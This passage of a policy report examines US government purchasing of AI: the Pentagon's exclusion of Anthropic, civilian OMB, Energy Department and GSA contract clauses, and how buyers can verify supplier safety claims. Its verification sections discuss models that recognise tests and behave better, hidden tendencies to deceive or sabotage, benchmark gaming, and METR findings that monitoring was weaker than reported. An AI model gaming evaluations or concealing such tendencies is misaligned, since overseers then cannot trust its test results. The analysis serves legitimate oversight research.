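The government can also stop its contractors from using a product, which puts far more revenue at risk. After Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, companies that had built Claude into what they sold to the military had to consider removing it. Estimates of the damage vary widely because they cover different kinds of business. The first five estimates below come from the March court filings, and the last comes from unnamed insiders who spoke to Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

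| What Anthropic might lose | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150m a year, immediately |
| 2026 revenue from work for the Pentagon alone | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Expected recurring revenue from the whole public sector | Much or all of more than $500m a year |
| Revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50–100% |
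| 2026 revenue across the whole business | "Multiple billions of dollars" |
| Direct and indirect contracts over the coming years | Tens of billions of dollars |

The dispute also hurt Anthropic's business with customers that had no connection to defence. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that one partner had switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, eliminating more than $100m of expected revenue. The dispute disrupted negotiations worth about $180m with financial institutions. A financial technology company halved a $10m contract, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon.

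If "multiple billions" means $3bn, exclusion would cost Anthropic 30 times as much revenue as the Pentagon agreement could bring in each year. At the 40 per cent margin assumed for the hypothetical $500m contract, the company would lose $1.2bn in profit. A developer would then adopt a $75m safety practice if it reduced the chance of exclusion by more than 6.25 percentage points, compared with 37.5 points for the $500m contract. The threat of exclusion could therefore justify safety spending that the contracts alone would not.

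The multibillion-dollar estimate deserves caution. Anthropic was asking a court for emergency relief and had a strong incentive to stress the damage. Four days before the company sued, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected, because the designation covered only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. The estimate and this reassurance could both be true, because the ban that Hegseth announced on social media was much broader than the formal notice. Anthropic's finance chief had based the estimate partly on how likely customers were to believe the broadest version of the ban.

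Nobody found out what that version would have cost, because a court blocked it on 26 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that defence contractors had begun to reassess their reliance on Claude before then, and that many were looking to end it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes the appeals court in Washington as accepting that Anthropic had documented "some potentially significant financial losses".

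Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and a few months into the standoff, according to Quartz, though it might have grown faster without the designation. As of October, the prospectus for its share sale still described the damage as a possibility: Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A smaller developer, or one that relied more on defence contractors, would have much more to fear.

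Exclusion also burdens the government and its suppliers. Trade associations told the district court that their members faced having to re-engineer products containing Claude to keep their Pentagon contracts. Insiders cited by Axios thought rivals might need months to match Claude for military work, which helps explain the six-month phase-out.

Dropping an AI supplier is becoming easier for the department. In June, Roytburg reports, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider. Having several suppliers makes its threat to exclude any one of them more believable. It could use that threat to demand better tests for dangerous capabilities, but it has used the threat against Anthropic to demand the removal of safety limits.

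## What US civilian purchasing rules ask of AI suppliers

While the Pentagon was using its purchasing power to remove limits from AI models, civilian agencies were getting new rules for buying AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget tells agencies what their contracts must cover. Departments turn those instructions into contract clauses, and GSA writes the terms of the contracts it runs for other agencies.

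Most of these rules concern accuracy, government data and political neutrality. Two clauses, one from the Energy Department and one from GSA, also require suppliers to tell the government about changes that weaken a model's safeguards. Of all the rules, these clauses come closest to the practices relevant to catastrophic risk.

### Buying AI that works

In autumn 2024 the Biden administration issued M-24-18, a memo on buying AI responsibly. It called for extra precautions where an agency's use of AI could affect people's rights or safety. Whether the precautions applied depended on how the agency used a system, not on what else the underlying model could do. The memo applied to solicitations from 23 March 2025, and the Trump administration replaced it on 3 April, so it governed new purchases for less than two weeks.

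The replacement, M-25-22, is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by the budget office's director, Russell Vought. It asks agencies to keep the market competitive, check that AI performs well and involve officials with different expertise in the purchase. The memo covers solicitations issued from the end of September 2025, but excludes the intelligence agencies, national security systems and ordinary software with a little AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

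Every AI contract under the memo must deal with five subjects:

- **Data and ownership.** The supplier may never use an agency's non-public inputs, or the model's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.
- **Privacy.** The supplier must follow federal privacy rules when it handles personal information.
- **Lock-in.** The agency must be able to move its data and models to another supplier without prohibitive cost.
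- **High-impact uses.** The contract must provide for minimum risk management where AI is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, access to services, lives or safety.
- **Testing.** The agency must be able to monitor the system's performance, risks and effectiveness regularly, for instance every quarter.

The testing rules are fairly demanding. An agency that buys a system to sort benefit claims, for example, should test it on data that resembles real claims and that the supplier cannot see in advance. The supplier has to give the agency enough access and time to finish the tests. If the agency lets the supplier run them instead, it must demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. These rules would make it hard for a supplier to hide an unreliable product, so developers that sell to civilian agencies have a commercial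 reason to reduce errors.

The same rules would do little to reveal a dangerous model. An agency identifies high-impact AI by its use, so a system that recommends treatments to veterans qualifies, but a frontier model that drafts meeting notes does not, even if it could help somebody design a pathogen. The memo calls for each agency to assemble a team for AI purchases, and lists likely experts in purchasing, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgeting and law. That team could spot a leak of personal data or a discriminatory decision, but would probably have no one who could judge whether a model helps with biological weapons. The memo doesn't mention biological misuse or the use of AI for hacking.

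Vought's memo lets agencies pay more for better work through contract incentives, as long as the measures behind those incentives match the agency's goals. It links these payments to performance and to how well a system works with other systems, so a developer could earn a bonus for accuracy. An agency would have to read the memo very loosely to justify a bonus for securing model weights.

One of the memo's ideas for scoring bids can weaken the incentive to keep AI models secure. To avoid dependence on one supplier, an agency can favour bidders that offer their products, including AI models, under open-source licences. Anyone can copy an openly released model and remove its safeguards, so a developer that wins points this way can no longer protect the weights. That matters little for a small model that sorts documents, and openness lets outsiders inspect how a model works. A frontier developer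 is also unlikely to publish its best model to win a few points in a federal bid. But the memo suggests no similar credit for a developer that keeps a dangerous model secure.

The rules against lock-in could matter more. They make it easier for an agency to leave a supplier, which gives it more power over careless developers and also, as in the Pentagon's case, over cautious ones.

### Truthfulness and neutrality

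In December 2025 the budget office issued M-26-04, which carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

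Truth-seeking overlaps with what ordinary buyers mean by reliability. A tax office, for example, has good reason to want a model that admits when it does not know the answer. Truth-seeking is also loosely connected to loss of control, since researchers who study that danger worry about models that deceive their users. But the memo's honesty tests cover how a model handles ambiguous questions, so they would not reveal whether it secretly sabotages work.

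Agencies must ask for four things whenever they solicit a language model:

1. an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
2. a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test results;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials;
4. a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Two of these, the acceptable use policy and the system card, are relevant to safety apart from political bias. By asking for an acceptable use policy, the budget office assumed that a supplier would limit how customers use its model. A month later Hegseth told the Pentagon to find models without such limits. System cards describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and frontier developers often use them to report tests of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking. Civilian agencies may therefore already be collecting these results.

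Collecting a document does not reward the developer for what is in it. The memo's "and/or" wording allows for the fact that few suppliers produce all three cards, and it apparently lets a supplier offer a data card alone. The leading developers already publish system cards, so meeting this minimum takes them almost no extra work and changes little, beyond giving them a reason to keep publishing. However, a footnote lets agencies use the disclosures more broadly to compare bids, provided that the solicitation includes relevant scoring factors. An agency could therefore score a bid higher for a thorough system card without any new rule.

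An agency that wants more assurance can ask for "enhanced" disclosure, which covers training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), the kinds of output that safety filters block, the results of bias tests and any changes a reseller has made. Here the government is interested in safety filters as a possible source of bias. A supplier might also have to list changes it made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. As written, this would include changes made for a European or state safety law. The memo does not penalise such changes, but developers may wonder why an agency wants to know about them.

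Agencies often buy models through resellers or software firms, and the memo acknowledges that the information they get then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. It advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, and to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, so a developer planning several years ahead cannot assume that even these modest demands will last.

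### What the Energy Department added

The Department of Energy wrote memo M-26-04 into its contract clause in spring 2026. The clause goes beyond the memo in several places that relate to safety.

The clause requires a supplier to give written notice before making material changes to a model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content-moderation settings, if the changes are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of what the government receives. On request, the supplier must also describe the adversarial testing it did before deployment. M-26-04 mentions this testing only as a way to find bias, but the clause does not limit it to that purpose. An official could apparently use the clause to ask a developer how it tested whether its model would help someone make biological weapons.

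The clause makes the transparency obligations and the two principles conditions of payment. A developer that quietly weakened a safety policy covered by the clause could therefore lose its payment and might face a claim under the False Claims Act.

The notice duty covers only changes that affect "outputs used by the Government". If a developer removed its safeguards against biological misuse for consumers but kept them for the Energy Department, the public would be in more danger. The developer would probably not have to notify the department, however, because the department's own outputs would be unchanged. The clause also calls for a description of past tests, but it does not specify which dangers a developer must test for or what it should do after a bad result.

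The letter that introduced the clause suggests another way to reward careful suppliers, telling contracting officers to include scoring criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability". The risks on the Energy Department's list of matters to assess before a purchase concern civil rights, privacy, cybersecurity, data quality, bias and human oversight, so a bidder would gain most by doing well on those. Officials could add dangerous capabilities to the criteria, but they would have to do so on their own initiative.

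The department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, so someone there might naturally think of it. But the clause largely leaves out the people in the department who know most about weapons. It does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run the department's laboratories and weapons plants. The department said the principles were hard to apply to research and that more guidance would follow. The clause also exempts national security systems, though the department encourages officials to apply it to them where practicable.

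### How GSA's clause lost its licence

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, matters more than any one department's because agencies across the government buy through GSA's contracts. It went through two public drafts in 2026 before GSA settled the text.

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March, three days after Hegseth formalised the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. Suppliers would have had to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would have prevailed over any conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that it overrode suppliers' safety policies. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated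 AI Contract Clause* (2026), the licence terms also barred refusals based on a supplier's own policies.

This was close to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule, but for civilian work, where autonomous weapons would rarely have come up but safety filters might have. If the March draft had been in force in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could have argued that Claude's refusals of some of the agency's requests broke the contract. A developer could still have adjusted its filters for a trusted health agency, but it would have lost the right to decide which requests were too dangerous to answer.

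Small suppliers had a different problem, which Baker Botts illustrates with a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been certifying that its AI provider complied with every part of the clause, even though it used the provider's model under standard, non-negotiable online terms.

After strong objections from industry, GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft narrowed the broad licence, limited what a supplier would owe for replacing its system, protected trade secrets, and gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination for cause. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the better protection for contractors'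 intellectual property (PSC, 2026).

In other respects the June draft was tougher. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that its duty on unbiased AI was stricter than in the March draft. The clause now named four kinds of AI supplier and, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, its requirements had to flow down the entire supply chain, even to firms with no federal contract. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had serious objections, including to the neutrality terms and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

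GSA gave up its licence within about three months, whereas the Pentagon excluded Anthropic to defend a similar demand. The difference is probably due in part to how each agency negotiated. GSA proposed one set of terms to everybody, so many companies had the same reason to object at once, and they did so in public. The Pentagon dealt with its AI suppliers one at a time, and another developer was ready to sign within hours. GSA's change of position is good news for developers that want to limit how customers use their models, but a less encouraging precedent for anyone who wants GSA to impose an expensive safety requirement, because the same companies could resist that too.

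### What the final clause requires

GSA announced the final version on 28 September 2026, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a class deviation from GSA's own purchasing regulations. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that tracks these deviations, lets contracting staff use new language immediately, before it becomes mandatory. GSA planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule.

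According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply to a contractor's internal use of AI. The main duties are:

- **Data.** Companies that provide support services such as hosting and maintenance may see government data only as far as the contract requires. When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete the data and anything custom-made from it, including fine-tuned model weights, and must document the deletion.
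- **Violations.** The supplier must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- **Changes to the model.** The supplier has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less capable or truthful.
- **Testing.** The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.
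- **Suspension.** The government may stop using the model at any time.

Besides the documents that officials upload, the clause protects "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. A log showing that one office had suddenly started asking about a particular country's ports might qualify, even if no single question was sensitive. The definition resembles a test that Tillipman had proposed to GSA in July.

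The duty to report weaker guardrails is the most interesting term for AI safety. When Anthropic cut its safeguard interventions in September, customers could not tell whether the filters had become more accurate or just less sensitive. The clause would give federal customers some of that information. The notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any negative effects it found, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers. A developer could use the notice to show that its filter had become more accurate, but would have to say so if it had only loosened the filter.

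The duty is weak because the supplier decides in the first instance whether a change is material and whether it weakens anything. The government also receives notice only after the change, because the seven days run from when the supplier identifies it. If a developer adjusts a filter on 2 November and discovers on 20 November that more harmful requests are getting through, its notice is due by 27 November, 25 days after the adjustment. The Energy Department's clause would require notice before 2 November if the effect was reasonably likely.

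The third weakness is that stricter safety measures can trigger the same notice. A new filter that refuses more legitimate requests might count as a change that degrades performance. The notice requirement is reasonable for customers who depend on the model, but it means the developer has paperwork to do, and may annoy a customer, whether it tightens or loosens the filter.

The government's right to test is broad enough to cover dangerous capabilities, because GSA's list includes safety and "other factors determined by the Government". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the wording, under which the government "reserves the right" to run these assessments. Agencies don't have to use that right, and an official buying a tool to summarise documents has little reason to test it for help with weapons. Zava adds that the government can run its own benchmarks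 on the system as its staff use it, and that the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the tools. These tests help the government judge how safely the product behaves in its hands, but they don't assess the developer's security or the models it uses only internally.

Other terms help mainly with reliability. Before replacing a major version of a model, a supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. For AI agents, the supplier must provide a summary of recorded intermediate steps, which would also help someone investigating an agent that had acted against its instructions. But the duty doesn't cover unrecorded steps, so it gives suppliers little reason to record more.

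#### Who has to comply

The June draft covered suppliers according to their role, including model developers. The final clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this limit in the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

That is sensible for a clause about protecting data, but catastrophic risk depends heavily on what a model's developer does. Suppose a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers and the developer never sees the government's prompts. The developer might not count as a subcontractor under the clause, even though it is the only company that can test the model before release or change how it behaves. The cloud company remains responsible to the government and would have to report weaker guardrails, but it would first need to learn about them from the developer. It could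 require the developer to tell it in their agreement, though a small reseller would have much less power to do so.

The clause also treats some openly released models more leniently. A main contractor need not pass on the rules about foreign control for a "fully open" model, whose developer publishes its weights, code and data. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights. GSA seems to have based this distinction on how much outsiders can inspect. The distinction is an odd one for catastrophic risk, because anyone can remove the safeguards from either kind of model.

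#### How much a breach would cost

A supplier that breaks the clause could lose its contract, and in some cases would also have to help pay for removing its system. GSA capped that payment at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. The supplier would owe at most $2.5m on a $10m order, and at most 25 cents on an order at the $1 price that GSA negotiated for Claude in 2025. Losing future federal business would cost a frontier developer far more.

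Suspension is quicker and gives the government more discretion. The June version would have let the government suspend a model until the supplier fixed a performance problem, but the final wording dropped that condition. An official can therefore stop using a model without waiting for a dispute to end, whether the concern is that its guardrails are weaker or that it is too cautious.

Critics of the earlier drafts were mostly relieved. Tillipman's reaction to the near-disappearance of "unbiased AI principles" appears in the title of Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*. Suppliers now only have to make reasonable efforts to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the shorter version would do far less harm, but that an official could still use its broad language to put political pressure on a supplier.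 Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

Their criticism also applies to safety. If suppliers cannot tell what an official will regard as ideological, they cannot tell whether a refusal on ethical grounds will count against them. A developer that wants to keep federal customers might decide that a model that makes fewer such refusals is commercially safer, even though the licence that would have required one is gone.

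There is a reasonable case for leaving catastrophic risks out of these rules, since agencies are buying tools for office work and dozens of them would waste effort repeating specialised tests that CAISI can run once. The June 2026 order on advanced AI set up a central process for this. A purchasing clause could still support that process, for example by asking whether the developer took part. GSA finished its clause more than three months after the order, and neither Will nor Zava describes such a question in it.

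The table shows how each rule relates to three meanings of safety: reliable and secure products, limits on what customers may do, and catastrophic-risk practices.

| Rule | Main requirements | Kind of safety it serves |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-18 (2024, replaced April 2025) | Extra precautions where an agency's use of AI affects rights or safety | Reliable products |
| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Data and privacy protection, easy switching between suppliers, regular testing | Reliable and secure products |
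| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Truthfulness, neutrality, a use policy and a model, system or data card | Reliable products; may bring in information about catastrophic-risk practices |
| Department of Energy clause (spring 2026) | M-26-04's principles as conditions of payment, advance notice of changed safety policies, descriptions of adversarial tests on request | Reliable products; some information about catastrophic-risk practices |
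| GSA clause, March 2026 draft | A licence for any lawful government purpose, no refusals based on supplier policy | Secure products; would have overridden limits on customers |
| GSA clause, June 2026 draft | A narrower licence, stricter neutrality terms, flow-down to the whole supply chain | Reliable and secure products |
| GSA clause, final (October 2026) | Data limits, 72-hour notice of violations, seven-day notice of weaker guardrails, a government right to test | Reliable and secure products; some information about weakened safeguards against misuse |

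## Whether buyers can check what suppliers tell them

GSA's clause lets the supplier judge whether a change has weakened a model's guardrails. A supplier that doesn't want to report a change can usually convince itself that the change was immaterial, and the agency would struggle to show otherwise. Most safety requirements have the same weakness, because the buyer depends on what the supplier tells it.

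George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the cars left on the market get worse. Buyers of AI are in a similar position. If a careful developer and a careless one can provide the same documents, a buyer who relies on those documents has no basis for paying the careful one more.

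Suppose the buyer in the hypothetical $500m contract makes a set of dangerous-capability tests a minimum requirement. Doing the tests properly costs the developer $75m, as before, while producing convincing paperwork without doing them costs $5m. Either way, the developer has a 50 per cent chance of earning $200m in profit before these costs. Faking the tests therefore raises its expected profit from $25m to $95m.

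Few companies would invent a test result. A developer is more likely to run a cursory test, late in development and on an early version of the model, and describe it in the same words as a thorough one.

### What suppliers write when governments ask

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies that began with US state and local governments, publishes an "AI FactSheet" that asks suppliers 23 open-ended questions about matters such as training data, testing and intended use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025. Two reviewers scored the answers on a three-point scale. The study also included interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

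Suppliers explained the purpose of their products well, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score on that subject, but 22 got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those named a metric. One supplier claimed 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing". No supplier reported results on a public dataset, which a buyer could have used to repeat the test. The coalition's review mainly checks answers for completeness, not accuracy.

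The interviews suggest why. Suppliers knew that the coalition would publish many of the FactSheets in a searchable list, so they treated them partly as advertising. They also feared that rivals would use public-records laws to get anything more detailed. Some suppliers could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it.

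The suppliers were mostly small firms answering voluntarily, and frontier developers publish much more about their models, but the incentives are similar. Most of the suppliers also said they would support more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set their product apart. That fits Akerlof's argument, since careful suppliers lose the most when everyone can make the same claims without having to prove them.

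For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that suppliers often left out basic facts unless the city asked, and that staff new to AI did not know what to ask. One city bought a chatbot without ever discussing with the supplier the chance that it would give wrong answers. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities were over-represented, so smaller cities probably cope less well than the study suggests.

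Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use the system, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. Many purchases also went unreviewed. In some cities, staff could buy cheap tools with a government card without telling the technology department. Cities also adopted contracts that another government had already signed, often without renegotiating them. Tying scrutiny to price works badly for AI because a powerful model can cost almost nothing, as in GSA's $1 agreement for Claude.

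A checklist is useful only if someone can tell good answers from bad ones, and governments with more experience have had trouble too. In *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), Zick, Kortz and colleagues drew on officials' experience in Brazil, Singapore and Canada, and closely examined Canada's directive on automated decisions and a World Economic Forum purchasing guide. They found weaknesses in expertise, transparency and how governments sort systems by risk, and warned that such procedures can become performative.

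Federal agencies that request M-26-04's enhanced disclosures will face the same difficulty. In the FactSheet study, agencies often fell back on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, neither of which covers how dangerous a model is.

### What a system card lets a buyer check

A frontier developer's system card typically contains far more information than a FactSheet, but how much of it a buyer can confirm depends on the kind of statement.

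| Statement in a system card | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| How accurate the model is, or how often it refuses harmful requests | A buyer with ordinary access and a competent testing team |
| How well the model does on a biology or hacking test without its safeguards | Outside specialists to whom the developer gives special access |
| How many versions the developer tested, and whether it left out bad results | Someone who can read the developer's internal records |
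| How the developer protects model weights and restricts its own use of the model | An assessor working inside the company |
| That the model has no hidden tendency to deceive or sabotage | Nobody, with much confidence |

Buyers can most easily check the statements that affect their own work. Catastrophic risk depends mostly on the others.

Claims about a model's hidden tendencies are hard to check for reasons beyond lack of access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

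Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility that this happens more than the company believes as a limitation of its own case. A developer could therefore honestly publish a result that misleads everyone, including itself. An assessor who repeated the test would get the same result, so confirming that the developer ran the test properly does not confirm the developer's conclusion.

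System cards are still worth asking for, because once a developer publishes a specific claim, researchers, employees and later customers can contradict it.

### What specialists could confirm at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had far better access than any ordinary buyer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing their own goals was low in July 2026. The reviewers, all METR staff, read Anthropic's internal version of its risk report.

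The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer who read only the public report would have formed too favorable an impression.

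METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. METR expects different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic in 2026 follow a similar pattern:

- In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It worried that the model's awareness of tests had weakened the results. It would also have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has before a release.
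- In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.
- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

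The wording of a purchasing requirement would therefore matter a lot. Anthropic would easily meet a requirement for an independent review, but it would fail one for independent confirmation that the evidence rules out misalignment, and every other frontier developer probably would too. Buyers would also have to be careful about punishing suppliers for bad reviews. Anthropic let METR publish unflattering findings, and if it lost contracts because of them, its rivals would learn not to invite reviewers.

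### Testing on the buyer's behalf

Few agencies can test a frontier model themselves, so it makes sense for one office to do it for all of them. CAISI took a step toward this in March 2026 with a memorandum with GSA on testing for USAi. They planned to produce evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies, which GSA expected to reduce duplicated work and lower agencies' costs. CAISI would also help GSA choose benchmarks, interpret the results and test models by hand in real federal work.

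This would help with several of the problems city employees described. An official who does not know what to ask could use the guidelines, and one whose supplier reports "high accuracy" could compare models on the same test. It would do less about catastrophic risk. *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the subject as performance, security and functionality in users' workflows. Neither office said that an agency would have to reject a model that did badly.

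CAISI tests for more dangerous capabilities in its separate work with developers, but the buyers who need the results may not see them. A NIST (2026) presentation also puts supporting the spread of AI through the US economy first among CAISI's focus areas. Good testing can serve that aim, since agencies adopt products more readily when they trust them, but the aim also gives CAISI a reason to avoid blocking adoption.

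Accredited private assessors, as in FedRAMP, could handle more work than one small office. The main danger is that the supplier chooses and pays the assessor, who has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, plants hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

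A buyer could copy much of this by choosing the assessor and making the supplier pay. But the Gujarat auditors had established instruments for measuring smoke and dust. Independent assessors of loss-of-control risk would have no comparable instruments, however honest they were.

Buyers can also reserve a right to inspect. Under the GovAI Coalition's model contract, suppliers are to give governments a way to monitor and audit their systems, and GSA's clause gives the government a right to test. This right can influence a supplier even if the buyer seldom uses it, as long as the supplier thinks the buyer might. Experience with accessible technology is discouraging, since most agencies did not consistently check what suppliers had delivered. A right to inspect also covers only the company that signs the contract. When a city buys a chatbot from a small firm that uses another company's model,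 the firm can open its own records but not that company's.

### Liability for false certification

If buyers cannot check everything, they can at least make lying expensive. To win a case under the False Claims Act, the government generally has to prove four things:

1. The supplier made a false statement or acted fraudulently.
2. It did so knowingly. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth count as knowledge, but an honest mistake does not.
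3. The falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay.
4. It led the government to pay money, or to lose money it was owed.

Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. These lawsuits matter more for AI than for most products, because usually only a developer's employees know which tests it skipped.

In the hypothetical contract, faking the tests is worth $70m more to the developer than doing them. The developer wins the contract, and so risks the penalty, only half the time. For honesty to be more profitable, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must therefore exceed $140m. The chance of detection this requires depends on how much the developer stands to lose.

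| What the developer loses if caught | Amount | Chance of detection at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages, if the government lost the whole contract price | $1.5bn | 9% |
| Profit on wider business, if exclusion cost what Anthropic feared | $1.2bn | 12% |
| The profit on this contract | $200m | 70% |
| Triple damages, if the government lost a tenth of the price | $150m | 93% |
| Penalties on 24 monthly invoices, with no other loss | Less than $1m | None is high enough |

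The government's loss is hard to establish for catastrophic-risk practices. An agency that bought a model to summarise documents, and got good summaries, may have lost very little even if the developer never tested whether the model helps with biological weapons, because the danger fell on the public. The government could argue that it would have paid nothing for an untested model, and a court might accept this if the contract made the tests a clear condition of payment.

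No False Claims Act judgment or settlement over a frontier developer's safety claims seems to be public. Cybersecurity cases are the closest guide. In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8m after the Justice Department alleged that it had sold agencies systems with software weaknesses while claiming that the software met security standards. The settlement resolved a case brought by a former employee and included no finding of liability. The department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anybody had broken in. That reasoning would suit AI safety, where the aim is to punish skipped precautions before a disaster happens.

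Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records, and advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. The Texas attorney general alleged under the state's consumer law that this figure was probably wrong. In September 2024 the company settled, agreeing to explain its accuracy measures to customers, but it denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The hospitals had relied on a figure that they could not easily have checked themselves when they bought the tool.

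Liability works best when the supplier has made a precise factual statement, for example that it ran a named test on a named version of the model and got a certain score. A statement that the developer considers the risk low is an opinion, and it is hard to prove that the developer did not hold it. Suppliers' lawyers will therefore prefer certifications that promise a process or "reasonable efforts". A buyer that relies on liability but accepts vague certifications may have nothing it can enforce. A developer that makes precise promises also takes on more legal risk than one that does not.

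### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers' main objection to closer checks is that they would give away trade secrets. One supplier in the FactSheet study would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". The objection is stronger for city governments than for federal agencies, because federal law lets agencies withhold trade secrets from public-records requests and makes it a crime for officials to disclose them without authority, while state rules vary.

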